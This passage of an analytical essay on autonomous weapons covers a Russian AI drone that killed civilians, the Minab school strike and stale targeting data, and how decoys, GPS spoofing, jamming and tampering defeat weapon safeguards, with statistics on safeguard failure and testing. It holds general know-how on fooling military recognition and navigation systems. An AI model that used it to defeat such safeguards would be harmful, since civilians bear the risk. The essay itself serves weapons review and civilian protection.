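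The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing model. It was one of about six flying together, and Ukrainian officials said that none of them was transmitting radio signals. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian investigators found in the wreckage of this drone and other Molniyas that struck the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They also contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars. The data on the modules were unencrypted, so the investigators could see stored images of terrain, which a drone can use to stay on course. They also examined code that they said showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

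From this, the investigators concluded that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would pick the final target. They believe the software picked the propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

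If the account is right, people made the first decision, which was to attack a petrol station in a city. None of the reports describes any military use that would have made the station a lawful target. Even if it was a lawful target, somebody still had to weigh the danger of blowing up propane tanks where people live and buy fuel. The operators could have foreseen that danger before launch.

The machine then chose its final target, and nothing suggests that this choice was mistaken. Petrol stations have propane tanks, and the software had apparently learned to look for them. A perfect recognition system would have made the same choice, and if the drone had reached that target, the explosion might have killed more people than it did.

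The collision killed these three people. The cause may have been a navigation failure, a mechanical fault or a building that the planned route didn't allow for, and the published evidence doesn't establish which. Terrain images can help a drone locate itself without showing how tall a building is. A pilot watching through the camera might have steered round the building, though pilots also hit buildings, and a jammed link might have left this pilot with no picture. It is misleading to say that a machine chose to kill civilians, because on the available evidence it selected tanks as targets and then flew into a block of flats.

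Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes instead that the operators programmed the drone to destroy the propane tanks. If an operator had chosen those particular tanks, the drone could count as only semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. The news reports suggest that the software chose them, but don't give enough detail to be sure.

The deaths and their location are not in serious doubt. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered modules were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But the technical account comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. They showed reporters the modules inside two other drones, and the newspaper's article didn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

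A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone. It doesn't prove that the software chose the target, because a drone without a link can also fly to a fixed point that a person has entered. The strongest evidence for autonomous selection is the code, but readers have to rely on the experts' account of it. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July and says that Russia had been testing such drones over the city since May, which supports that account. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. That is probably right, though most of the headlines overstated how certain it is.

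### Friendly chaff in the Gulf

The drone's operators could at least have looked at a map of the building. A commander has less warning when his own side changes the surroundings during an attack, as happened off Kuwait on 25 February 1991.

The battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions when an Iraqi battery on the coast fired an anti-ship missile. The Missouri released chaff, clouds of metal-coated fibres that reflect radar, to draw the missile away. A few kilometres off, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun set to find targets automatically. In the official account, the gun locked onto the chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The damage was slight. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the missile.

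The usual argument for Phalanx, that little at sea resembles an attack, failed here because a friendly ship's proper response to a missile resembled one. Both crews were following sensible procedures against the same missile, and each ship's defence was safe enough on its own. The gun's rule also didn't account for what lay behind the target, so nothing stopped it from firing towards a battleship.

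Some people familiar with the incident doubt the official account. Chaff drifts slowly, and Phalanx normally ignores slow objects, so they suspect that an operator on the Jarrett fired by accident. There is no evidence for that, and nobody disputes that the rounds came from the Jarrett. If the doubters are right, the incident is an example of human error instead.

Either way, blocking fire in the direction of known friendly ships would have helped. It would also have opened a gap in the frigate's defences on that side, and the gap has to move whenever either ship does. Decoys are awkward in another respect. A navy that tests its gun alone on a range may never find out how it behaves beside another ship's chaff, and the same goes for smoke, flares and other drones on land. (Decoys that an enemy uses on purpose are a separate matter.)

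### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike did not involve an autonomous weapon, though the US campaign used AI software to help plan strikes. The attack is a clear recent example of the harm that relying on old data can cause. A weapon that carries a stored list of targets depends on the same kind of records, and nobody looks at the building before impact.

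Satellite pictures show how the record went out of date. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. A wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. The school also had its own website. There is no final death toll. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

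There is strong evidence that the United States carried out the strike, although the government has not directly accepted responsibility. According to Egypt Independent's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026), a republished CNN report, the military's first two assessments had pointed to an American strike within a week. President Trump had at first blamed Iran. By late November the Pentagon still hadn't released the findings of its investigation, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials.

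An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site of the Minab school strike had changed, but recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database, and the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) also cites a claim by CNN's sources that senior officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

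Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, the missile hit where people had aimed it, and better guidance would have made no difference. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department reject its findings.

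The most disputed question is what part AI played. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it was probably an ordinary human mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion, citing former officers and people familiar with the campaign who thought the base had probably been on a list that the military had compiled over decades. Albergotti also argues that AI might well have noticed the school. By September, however, Pentagon investigators had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with poor intelligence and old images, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

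The two versions can be reconciled. People let the record become outdated, and the Maven Smart System, planning software made by the American company Palantir, may have passed it on. According to the same summary, some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, those staff were relying on a safeguard that nobody had agreed to provide, which would be a human failure that the software made easier.

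The speed of the strikes made this worse, with American and Israeli forces hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, said that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which only copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. An autonomous weapon could speed them up further by removing the last person who might have asked about the football pitch.

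A no-strike list drawn from the same stale records would probably have missed the school too. An expiry date on every target record would be a more useful safeguard, because software would block an attack on an expired target until someone had checked it against recent images. If each check took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 63 analysts, which is not much for a military that had weeks or years to prepare. Planners would have to set the expiry before launch, and the weapon would have to leave alone any target that expired during its flight.

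However, the date is reliable only if the reviewer checked the target carefully. According to Albergotti, reviewers normally look over such targets in the last day or two before a strike, and they would have had little reason to doubt this one unless they compared new images with old ones. A hurried reviewer could renew the date on a school in a few seconds, making the record look more trustworthy than before.

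## When an adversary interferes with the weapon or its rules

An enemy searches for a weapon's weak points, so trials can understate how often the weapon will fail in combat. Suppose recognition software misses 5 per cent of tanks in trials. Software usually misses a tank for a reason, such as an unusual viewing angle, rather than at random. A tank crew that learns what causes the misses can recreate those conditions every time, and the miss rate rises towards 100 per cent.

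Scharre points out that everyone who works on an airliner or a nuclear power station wants it to run safely, while a military system always has somebody trying to make it fail. An enemy can break into its software or send it false data. He can also exploit its predictable behaviour without any access to the weapon.

Scharre cites the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. American prosecutors later charged a London trader with using algorithms to manipulate the market, though independent researchers think several causes combined to produce the crash. Exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast, but in war nobody can call a halt for both sides.

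### Decoys and disguises

Additional Protocol I expressly allows camouflage, decoys and misinformation, provided they don't abuse the protection the law gives to civilians, the wounded and others. A weapons reviewer should therefore expect an enemy to use them.

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a British carrier group from about 30 miles away and turned for home. An Exocet flies to the expected position of its target, then switches on a radar and searches for a suitably large ship. The frigate HMS Ambuscade fired chaff as a decoy. According to the official explanation in Hansard (1983), the record of the British Parliament, the missiles failed to find a warship and locked on to the container ship Atlantic Conveyor, at the edge of their search area. Twelve people died, and the losses listed in Hansard (1982) include three Chinook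 and six Wessex helicopters.

Brooks (2022), a former officer of the ship, reconstructs the attack from logs, witnesses and the inquiry report in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* He concludes that the pilots had probably aimed at the carrier HMS Hermes. He thinks the missiles probably locked briefly onto chaff, flew through it and searched again. Hermes had turned her bow towards them, which made her a smaller target on radar. The Conveyor was turning side-on, following an order from Hermes that Brooks suspects had been garbled. She had no chaff of her own because there had been no time to fit the launchers.

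The chaff diverted the missiles from their first target, but they then hit the Atlantic Conveyor. Their rule was roughly to attack a large ship in the area and to look for another if the first echo disappeared. A decoy that fools such a weapon may only redirect the attack to something else that matches the rule. The Conveyor was carrying military helicopters and cluster bombs, so she was a lawful target, though not the intended one. The missiles could have hit a neutral ferry in her place just as easily. A reviewer should find out what a weapon does after it loses its target, because searching again makes it harder to defeat but endangers everyone nearby.

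Human crews also mistook chaff for targets. Brooks thinks the carrier HMS Invincible probably fired six anti-aircraft missiles at chaff clouds that Hermes had released.

People can also beat a detector without knowing anything about software. In his book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a test of a system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to detect people. According to WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), engineers spent a week training it to identify marines in the field, then put it in an exposed position and let the marines approach. Two somersaulted for 300 yards, two crept up under a cardboard box, and another walked along disguised as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight marines. In a passage quoted by Business Insider, Scharre explains that it had learned to detect people walking. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera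 by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that the marines needed only a day to work out how to beat it.

Business Insider notes that the date of the exercise is unclear, and current software might well recognise a somersaulting man. The more lasting lesson is that deceiving the software took little effort compared with the week spent training it. The software failed to detect people who were there. In a sentry robot, that error harms the robot's own side, but in a weapon meant to break off when it detects a person near the target, it removes the safeguard. Such a weapon may also miss a family sheltering under a tarpaulin, who may look no more like people walking than the marines in their box did.

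Researchers have repeatedly shown that a printed patch or a few stickers can make recognition software miss a person or misread a road sign. Training the software on deceptive pictures recovers some of the lost accuracy, mainly against tricks similar to those it was trained on, but often makes the software slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures. Adding a second kind of sensor makes deception harder, because a decoy has to fool both. But most published figures come from laboratories, and armies have little reason to reveal how well their seekers resist decoys. A reviewer therefore needs results from trials in which an independent team tried to fool the specific weapon under review, and to know how long the team had.

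### A boundary in the wrong place

An enemy can defeat an area limit by misleading the weapon's navigation, which often relies partly on satellites. 1News' *Stray Ukrainian drones over Europe as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) explains the two main kinds of interference. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals so that the receiver can't calculate its position, while spoofing imitates them so that it calculates a false one. Spoofing is harder to guard against because the receiver may show nothing wrong, whereas a jammed weapon can detect that it has no position and switch to another navigation method or break off the attack.

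The search box in the earlier example measured 5 by 4 kilometres, and every strike had to fall at least 300 metres inside its edge. A position error of 300 metres uses up that buffer. If false signals shift the weapon's position by 2 kilometres along the longer side, about 39 per cent of the ground it may strike lies outside the approved box. A shift of 5 kilometres puts all of that ground outside. The weapon's log would still record that it had stayed inside the boundary.

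Ukraine's long-range drones have missed by far more than that. In August 2025, people found drone wreckage and a crater in Tartu County, Estonia. The country's security service suspected that Russian jamming had diverted a Ukrainian drone on its way to Russia, according to The War Zone's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War*. In March 2026, drones crashed in all three Baltic states within three days, and one struck the chimney of an Estonian power station. OSW, a Warsaw think tank, considers Russian electronic warfare the likely cause in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026).

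On 7 May 2026, two drones hit an oil depot at Rezekne, 40 kilometres inside Latvia. Höller (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* that the four damaged tanks were empty and nobody was injured. The defence minister resigned, and a week after the strike the prime minister announced that she would resign too. More drones strayed on 11 November, when authorities briefly told people in parts of Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia to take shelter. One warning covered Kaunas, a city of about 300,000, according to Sytas and Golubkova's Reuters report, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026). By early December, Estonia alone had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace that year, six of which came down on its territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian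 airspace 39 times* (2026).

It is less certain that Russia steers the drones there on purpose. The Ukrainian and Lithuanian foreign ministers say it does, and Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* describes how quickly Russian officials used the crashes for propaganda. But Russia would also want to disrupt navigation around its Baltic ports to protect them, and this could send some drones over the border unintentionally. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, lists other possible causes, including route-setting mistakes and damage from Russian air defences. He said Ukraine had used thousands of drones against targets in Russia near Estonia over the period. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 2 per cent strayed into Estonia.

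Long-range drones commonly fly to a fixed point that people have chosen, so these incidents are evidence about navigation more than about autonomous targeting. If such a drone gets lost, it explodes where it comes down. A lost autonomous weapon could search Latvia for anything that fits its target profile, and it might attack a Latvian oil tank because it looks much like a Russian one. The area limit can't prevent this, because the weapon checks the limit against its false position. A second, independent method of navigation, such as matching the ground to stored images, might prevent it if the weapon also holds fire whenever the two methods disagree.

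### The jammer and the veto

Autonomy is attractive to an army because an autonomous weapon can keep operating when an adversary jams its radio link. But the operator needs that same link to stop an attack, so the weapon is most useful to the army when nobody can correct it.

The dilemma is sharpest for a drone that asks its operator before each attack while the link works and chooses its own targets when the link fails. The enemy can then remove the operator's approval by jamming the link. In the earlier example, a weapon with one warhead hit a civilian vehicle in about 10 per cent of searches under the planned conditions. If an operator watching the video would stop nine in ten of those mistakes, trials with a working link would show an error rate of about 1 per cent, but the rate would return to about 10 per cent once the enemy jammed the link. A reviewer should judge the weapon by the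 higher figure.

Directive 3000.09 exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from the Department of Defense's senior review only if the weapon has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. If a weapon is designed to select targets itself when jammed, its developer therefore can't skip the review by calling that mode a backup.

Designers have to decide in advance what the weapon will do when the link drops. The choice largely determines who bears the risk.

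| Response | Cost to the attacker | Who else is at risk | What the enemy gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break off and self-destruct | The weapon and the target, and perhaps support for troops under fire | People beneath the wreckage | A jammer becomes a complete defence |
| Return | The target, and time | People on the way back and at the landing site, near a live warhead | The same defence, and perhaps a clue to the launch site |
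| Continue to a target that a person chose | Little | Anyone who has reached the target since that choice | Little |
| Continue to search for targets | Little at first | Civilians, surrendering soldiers and friendly forces anywhere in the area | A chance to use decoys with no operator watching |

A weapon that has also lost satellite navigation may be unable to return, even though that sounds like the safest option. Small one-way drones often lack the fuel or battery to return.

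A weapon that continues after losing its link may do very different things. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "last mile targeting", in which software takes over after the link fails, from weapons that are autonomous throughout an attack. It argues that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, which seems right here. If a drone flying at 30 metres a second loses its link 600 metres from a vehicle its pilot has chosen, it reaches the vehicle 20 seconds later. A child could run into the road in that time, but the pilot's judgement is only 20 seconds old. If the drone instead goes on searching for an hour, it may attack a vehicle that no operator has seen.

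The directive leaves much of this open. It requires a weapon to end an attack or request more operator input if it can't complete the attack within the intended time, area and other limits. In that case, a weapon without a link must end the attack because it can't request input. But losing the link doesn't by itself breach a limit on time or area, so a weapon still within its limits can apparently continue the attack unless the commander has made a working link one of them.

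A reasonable default would be to give the weapon a few seconds to finish an attack on a target that a person has just chosen, and otherwise make it break off. Some commanders will object that this lets any enemy with a jammer defeat the weapon, which is a serious objection when troops are about to be overrun. Commanders could still authorise an autonomous search before launch, in an area they had checked for that purpose. The search would then at least be a named person's deliberate decision rather than a result of enemy jamming.

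### Tampering, and flaws that every copy shares

Armies increasingly want weapons whose behaviour they can change quickly through software. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, lists the logic that enforces rules of engagement among the things engineers could change without altering the hardware. Sofia and colleagues expect updates to AI models to take hours. Commanders' new orders would then take effect sooner, but anyone who gained control of the update system could also change what the weapons attack. The paper lists broken access control and failures in the software supply chain among the common weaknesses of civilian systems. Few cases of an enemy rewriting a weapon's targeting rules are publicly documented, which could reflect secrecy as much as good security.

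An adversary can read a weapon's rules more easily than rewrite them. Ukrainian investigators say they read the rules on unencrypted computers from Russian drones that struck Zaporizhzhia. An army that learns an enemy's target profile can take its time looking for gaps in it. One-way weapons are especially vulnerable to this because some will always crash without exploding.

The gaps matter more because every copy of the weapon has them. Suppose a commander launches 100 weapons, each with a 2 per cent chance of attacking the wrong thing. If the errors are independent, he can expect two mistakes, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in 10,000. If all 100 share a flaw that the enemy knows how to trigger, they may all go wrong at once. Scharre argues that people are naturally protected against this, because thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake. He is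 right about soldiers who judge separately, but those given the same bad briefing can all be wrong together, though some may still notice the problem.

He also thinks people are harder to hack. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably take it for an enemy trick, and an officer can dismiss target coordinates that turn out to be his own base. Engineers could program both checks into a weapon, but it is harder to guard against an absurd order that nobody thought of in advance.

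Commanders can limit the damage from a shared flaw by launching fewer weapons at once. If the 100 weapons go in ten waves and someone inspects the results after each, a new trick should spoil only the first ten. But the enemy gets time to recover between waves, and ten weapons may not get through his defences. How well this works also depends on the type of weapon. Scharre notes that a commander can stop launching Harpies after a bad strike but may be unable to recall those already in the air, while a reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Fitting different recognition software to different batches would also help, but testers would have to examine each version.

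Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity proportionate to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. These measures can stop an outsider from altering the software, taking over the controls or copying the target profile from a wrecked weapon. They are much weaker against a trusted supplier or insider who is authorised to make changes. They also don't prevent deception that leaves the software untouched, such as that used by the marines with the cardboard box and the crew of HMS Ambuscade. A digital signature on a set of rules can show who approved them, but the rules may still be easy to exploit.

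Other provisions of the directive deal with deception. Trials must give enough confidence that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and AI components should withstand spoofing. If developers modify an approved weapon, it may need a new senior review if the expected countermeasures are now substantially different. If only the enemy has changed, the directive relies on monitoring to show that the weapon needs more testing. This is sensible on paper, but the marines needed only a day, so the enemy will usually be quicker than the review unless units can suspend a weapon themselves when they see a new trick.

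### Red crosses and civilian cover

Some deception is illegal. Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, wounded or surrendering, and it separately bans improper use of the red cross emblem. It also forbids using civilians to shield military objects. But when one side breaks these rules, the other must still take precautions to spare civilians.

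Fixed rules cope badly with such abuse. Commanders who find red crosses on ammunition trucks might switch off a safeguard like Scholz and Galliott's, but real ambulances would then lose its protection too. A person watching might see soldiers unloading shells and treat that one vehicle differently. Even then, the law generally requires a warning, and where appropriate a reasonable time to comply, before an attack on a medical unit that has lost its legal protection. An autonomous weapon with no link to an operator has no obvious way to give that warning. It is better to leave the safeguard on and accept that some ammunition will get through, since a person can use another weapon to respond to confirmed abuse.

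A rule meant to protect civilians can draw the fighting towards them. If an enemy knows the earlier rule against attacking when a person is within 300 metres of the target, he has a strong reason to park his launchers beside occupied houses. He would have some reason to do so against human pilots too, but he can't be sure when a pilot will make an exception. Keeping the distance secret helps for a while, but the enemy can estimate it by noting which launchers survive. Secrecy also keeps legislators and outside lawyers from judging whether 300 metres is enough.

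## When safeguards malfunction, and how much testing can prove

Safeguards also fail without enemy interference. Batteries go flat, connectors corrode and software has bugs, so a reviewer should find out how often a self-destruct fuze or an abort receiver fails, as with any other part. For landmines, international law sets a maximum failure rate.

### Self-destructing mines and the M85

Amended Protocol II, a 1996 agreement under the CCW, sets a design standard for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, self-deactivation, which disables it when an essential component, usually the battery, runs out. With both mechanisms, no more than 1 activated mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

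If an army scattered 10,000 mines that exactly met this standard, 1,000 would still be live after a month and 10 after four months. The backup therefore has to disable 99 in every 100 mines that fail to self-destruct. This is easier than it sounds, because a flat battery disables a mine without any other part having to work. A drone's abort function, by contrast, needs power, a receiver and working software when something has already gone wrong.

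Mines have often been less reliable in the field than claimed. US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the Pentagon's claimed failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, roughly a dozen should have failed to self-destruct. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found well over 1,000 that had failed.

Israel's M85 is a small bomblet that artillery shells release by the dozen. It should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a self-destruct fuze should set it off shortly afterwards. Its maker claimed that less than 1 per cent would fail to explode. After Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern examined strike sites for *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) and put the figure at about 10 per cent.

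Dud rates from field surveys and makers' trials aren't perfectly comparable, because surveyors have to estimate how many bomblets landed and makers sometimes leave out duds that never armed. But the conditions also differed, since trials typically use flat, hard ranges, while many of the bomblets in Lebanon fell among vegetation or on soft ground. The self-destruct safeguard also depends on the same ribbon as the main fuze. The ribbon unfurls in the air to arm the bomblet, and the self-destruct delay starts only once the bomblet has armed, so if the ribbon tangles, both fail.

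In 2008, when states negotiated a treaty banning most cluster munitions, some wanted to exempt types with a low failure rate. The final text sets no such rate and exempts only weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must detect and engage a single target and have both electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The negotiators evidently trusted design requirements more than failure rates measured in tests.

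### Why extra safeguards can add little

Suppose a weapon has two safeguards, one that fails 1 time in 10 and one that fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail together 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 time in 1,000. Now suppose that in 1 mission in 200 a shared fault, such as a loss of electrical power, disables both. The chance that both fail becomes

1/200 + (199/200 × 1/1,000) ≈ 0.006

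This is about 6 in 1,000, and 5 of the 6 come from the shared fault. Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures. The table compares ways of reducing the risk.

| Design | Missions in which every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| Two safeguards, no shared fault | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| Two safeguards, shared fault in 1 mission in 200 | 6.0 in 1,000 |
| Add a third that fails 1 time in 10 and has the same shared fault | 5.1 in 1,000 |
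| Keep two, but halve the shared fault to 1 mission in 400 | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| Add a third that fails 1 time in 10 but escapes the shared fault | 0.6 in 1,000 |

A mediocre third safeguard with its own battery and sensor does far more good than one that shares them with the other safeguards. Shared parts can be hard to spot. An area limit and a return-to-base function may use the same navigation receiver, and every safeguard that works by changing course depends on the steering. In the Golden Horde bombs, a software fault kept new commands from reaching the steering.

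Scharre describes an extreme case at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan in 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and its backup generators started as planned. The earthquake also caused waves more than 40 feet high, which topped the 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. If each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about 1 in 85 billion.

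Safeguards for emergencies can also be broken for months before anyone notices. If an abort receiver breaks once every ten years on average and technicians check it once a year, it will be out of order about 5 per cent of the time, because each fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average. Monthly checks would cut that to about 0.4 per cent. Fully testing a self-destruct charge uses it up, so manufacturers have to test samples from each batch.

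Each added safeguard brings more false alarms. If three safeguards each mistakenly stop 5 per cent of attacks that should go ahead, independently of one another, the weapon will abandon about 14 per cent of them. Crews who depend on the weapon may then look for ways to switch a safeguard off.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that designers could find all such faults in advance. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

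His main example, which Scharre retells, was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open. All this took 13 seconds. The operators had about 2,000 alarms in their control room, and they needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the one stuck open.

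Scharre writes that the relief valve's indicator light failed. Official investigators found that the light had worked as designed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. A drone's control screen could mislead in the same way if it displayed "aborted" as soon as the command left the transmitter.

Scharre thinks autonomous weapons are prone to normal accidents because they remove the slack that a person provides. He compares weapons by damage potential, which is the harm a failing weapon could do before somebody corrects it. That may be one strike if a person approves each attack, or many if nobody can reach the weapon.

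He also counts a Patriot battery's 2003 shootdown of a British Tornado, which killed the crew, as a normal accident. This seems less convincing. The system that recognises friendly aircraft should have prevented the shot, but a Pentagon advisory panel said it "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had already exposed the problem. If the army had fixed it, the accident might have been prevented, however complex the rest of the system was.

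Accidents are inevitable over a long enough period because any weapon with a failure rate above zero will eventually fail. This is not very informative unless a reviewer also knows how soon to expect a failure. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 missions will take, on average, about 27 years to appear at one mission a day, or ten weeks at 1,000 missions a week.

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley were more hopeful in the 1980s. They studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that ran dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. On a carrier's flight deck, junior sailors could halt a landing, crews trained constantly, and officers encouraged people to report their own mistakes. The US Navy's submarine safety programme has a similar record. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963,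 the last of them USS Thresher. It then tightened its rules on design, materials and inspection, and has never lost a submarine certified under them.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear explosion, but he found many close calls, some involving the safety measures themselves. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar in Greenland. It had been flying there to help commanders tell an attack on the radar from a loss of communications. If the crash had caused a nuclear explosion, commanders could have mistaken it for an attack on the radar.

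The Berkeley researchers' findings apply fairly well to a ship's missile defences, since the crew works with the same system every day and can stop it. They apply much less well to a one-way drone after launch, because nobody is there to notice a small fault before a large one follows, and the drone usually destroys the evidence along with itself. Careful habits can help when people load the software, choose the area and investigate the results, but they can't make up for a safeguard that fails in the air.

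### What a clean run of trials proves

Suppose a safeguard works in 300 trials out of 300. Its failure rate might still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A safeguard with a failure rate of 1 per cent has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. Because that chance is below 5 per cent, 300 trials without a failure support a rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a rate below 3/n at the same confidence level. If the safeguard fails during the trials, more trials are needed to support the same rate.

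| Failure rate to support | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | About 300 | About 470 | About 630 |
| Below 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |
| Below 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 | About 63,000 |

Weapons trials are often much smaller. Brimstone hit its targets 21 times out of 22 in the RAF's 2005 trials. By the same method, this result supports only the claim that the missile misses less than about 20 per cent of the time. At $100,000 per missile, firing 3,000 would cost $300 million. Developers can save money by carrying the missile past targets on an aircraft without releasing it, but this tests only the seeker and not the fuze, the steering or the self-destruct charge.

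The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real missions. Three hundred passes over the same lorry on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300, and varied trials on dry ground provide almost no evidence about performance in mud. A developer would need about 7,200 trials without a failure (24 × 300) to support a failure rate below 1 per cent in each combination of four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, and day or night.

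Retesting can also distort the result. If a trial fails, engineers change something and start again. Suppose the changes don't help and the true failure rate stays at 1 per cent. Each series of 300 trials has about a 5 per cent chance of passing without a failure, so the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is about 40 per cent. A reviewer who saw only the last report would think the weapon had met the standard, so reviewers should ask for the failed series too.

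Some faults can't show up in short trials, however many are run. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A tiny rounding error in the battery's clock had grown for as long as the computer ran. After about 100 hours the clock was a third of a second out, so the radar searched for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its actual position. Corrected software arrived the day after the attack. The designers had expected crews to run the system for much shorter periods.

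### Simulation and the next update

A simulation that ran the real Patriot software for 100 hours could have revealed that fault without firing anything. Simulations can also repeat the same attack thousands of times with small changes, and include events too dangerous to stage, such as a child stepping out beside the target a second before impact.

A million simulated attacks are weaker statistical evidence than a million real ones, because they test the software only in conditions that engineers have modelled. If the simulator doesn't include mud, it can't show failures caused by mud. The best check is to rerun a sample of real trials in the simulator. If it doesn't reproduce the misses on the range, its other results deserve little trust.

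A software update raises another problem, because the earlier trials tested the old version. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a change to the map display, for example, does not affect the abort function, and then test only what changed. But retraining a recognition system may change its response to every picture, including ones it used to get right. The earlier results are still a reason to expect good performance, but they do not measure how well the retrained system performs.

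Armies have good reason to want frequent software updates. Sofia and colleagues call the mismatch between hardware bought over decades and software that must change within days the "lifecycle paradox". They recommend continuous simulation and incremental certification, so that each change needs fresh evidence only for the parts it affects. This approach would help a great deal if it worked for learned software. They schedule a demonstration of incremental certification for 2027 to 2029 and validation under real operational conditions for 2029 to 2030.

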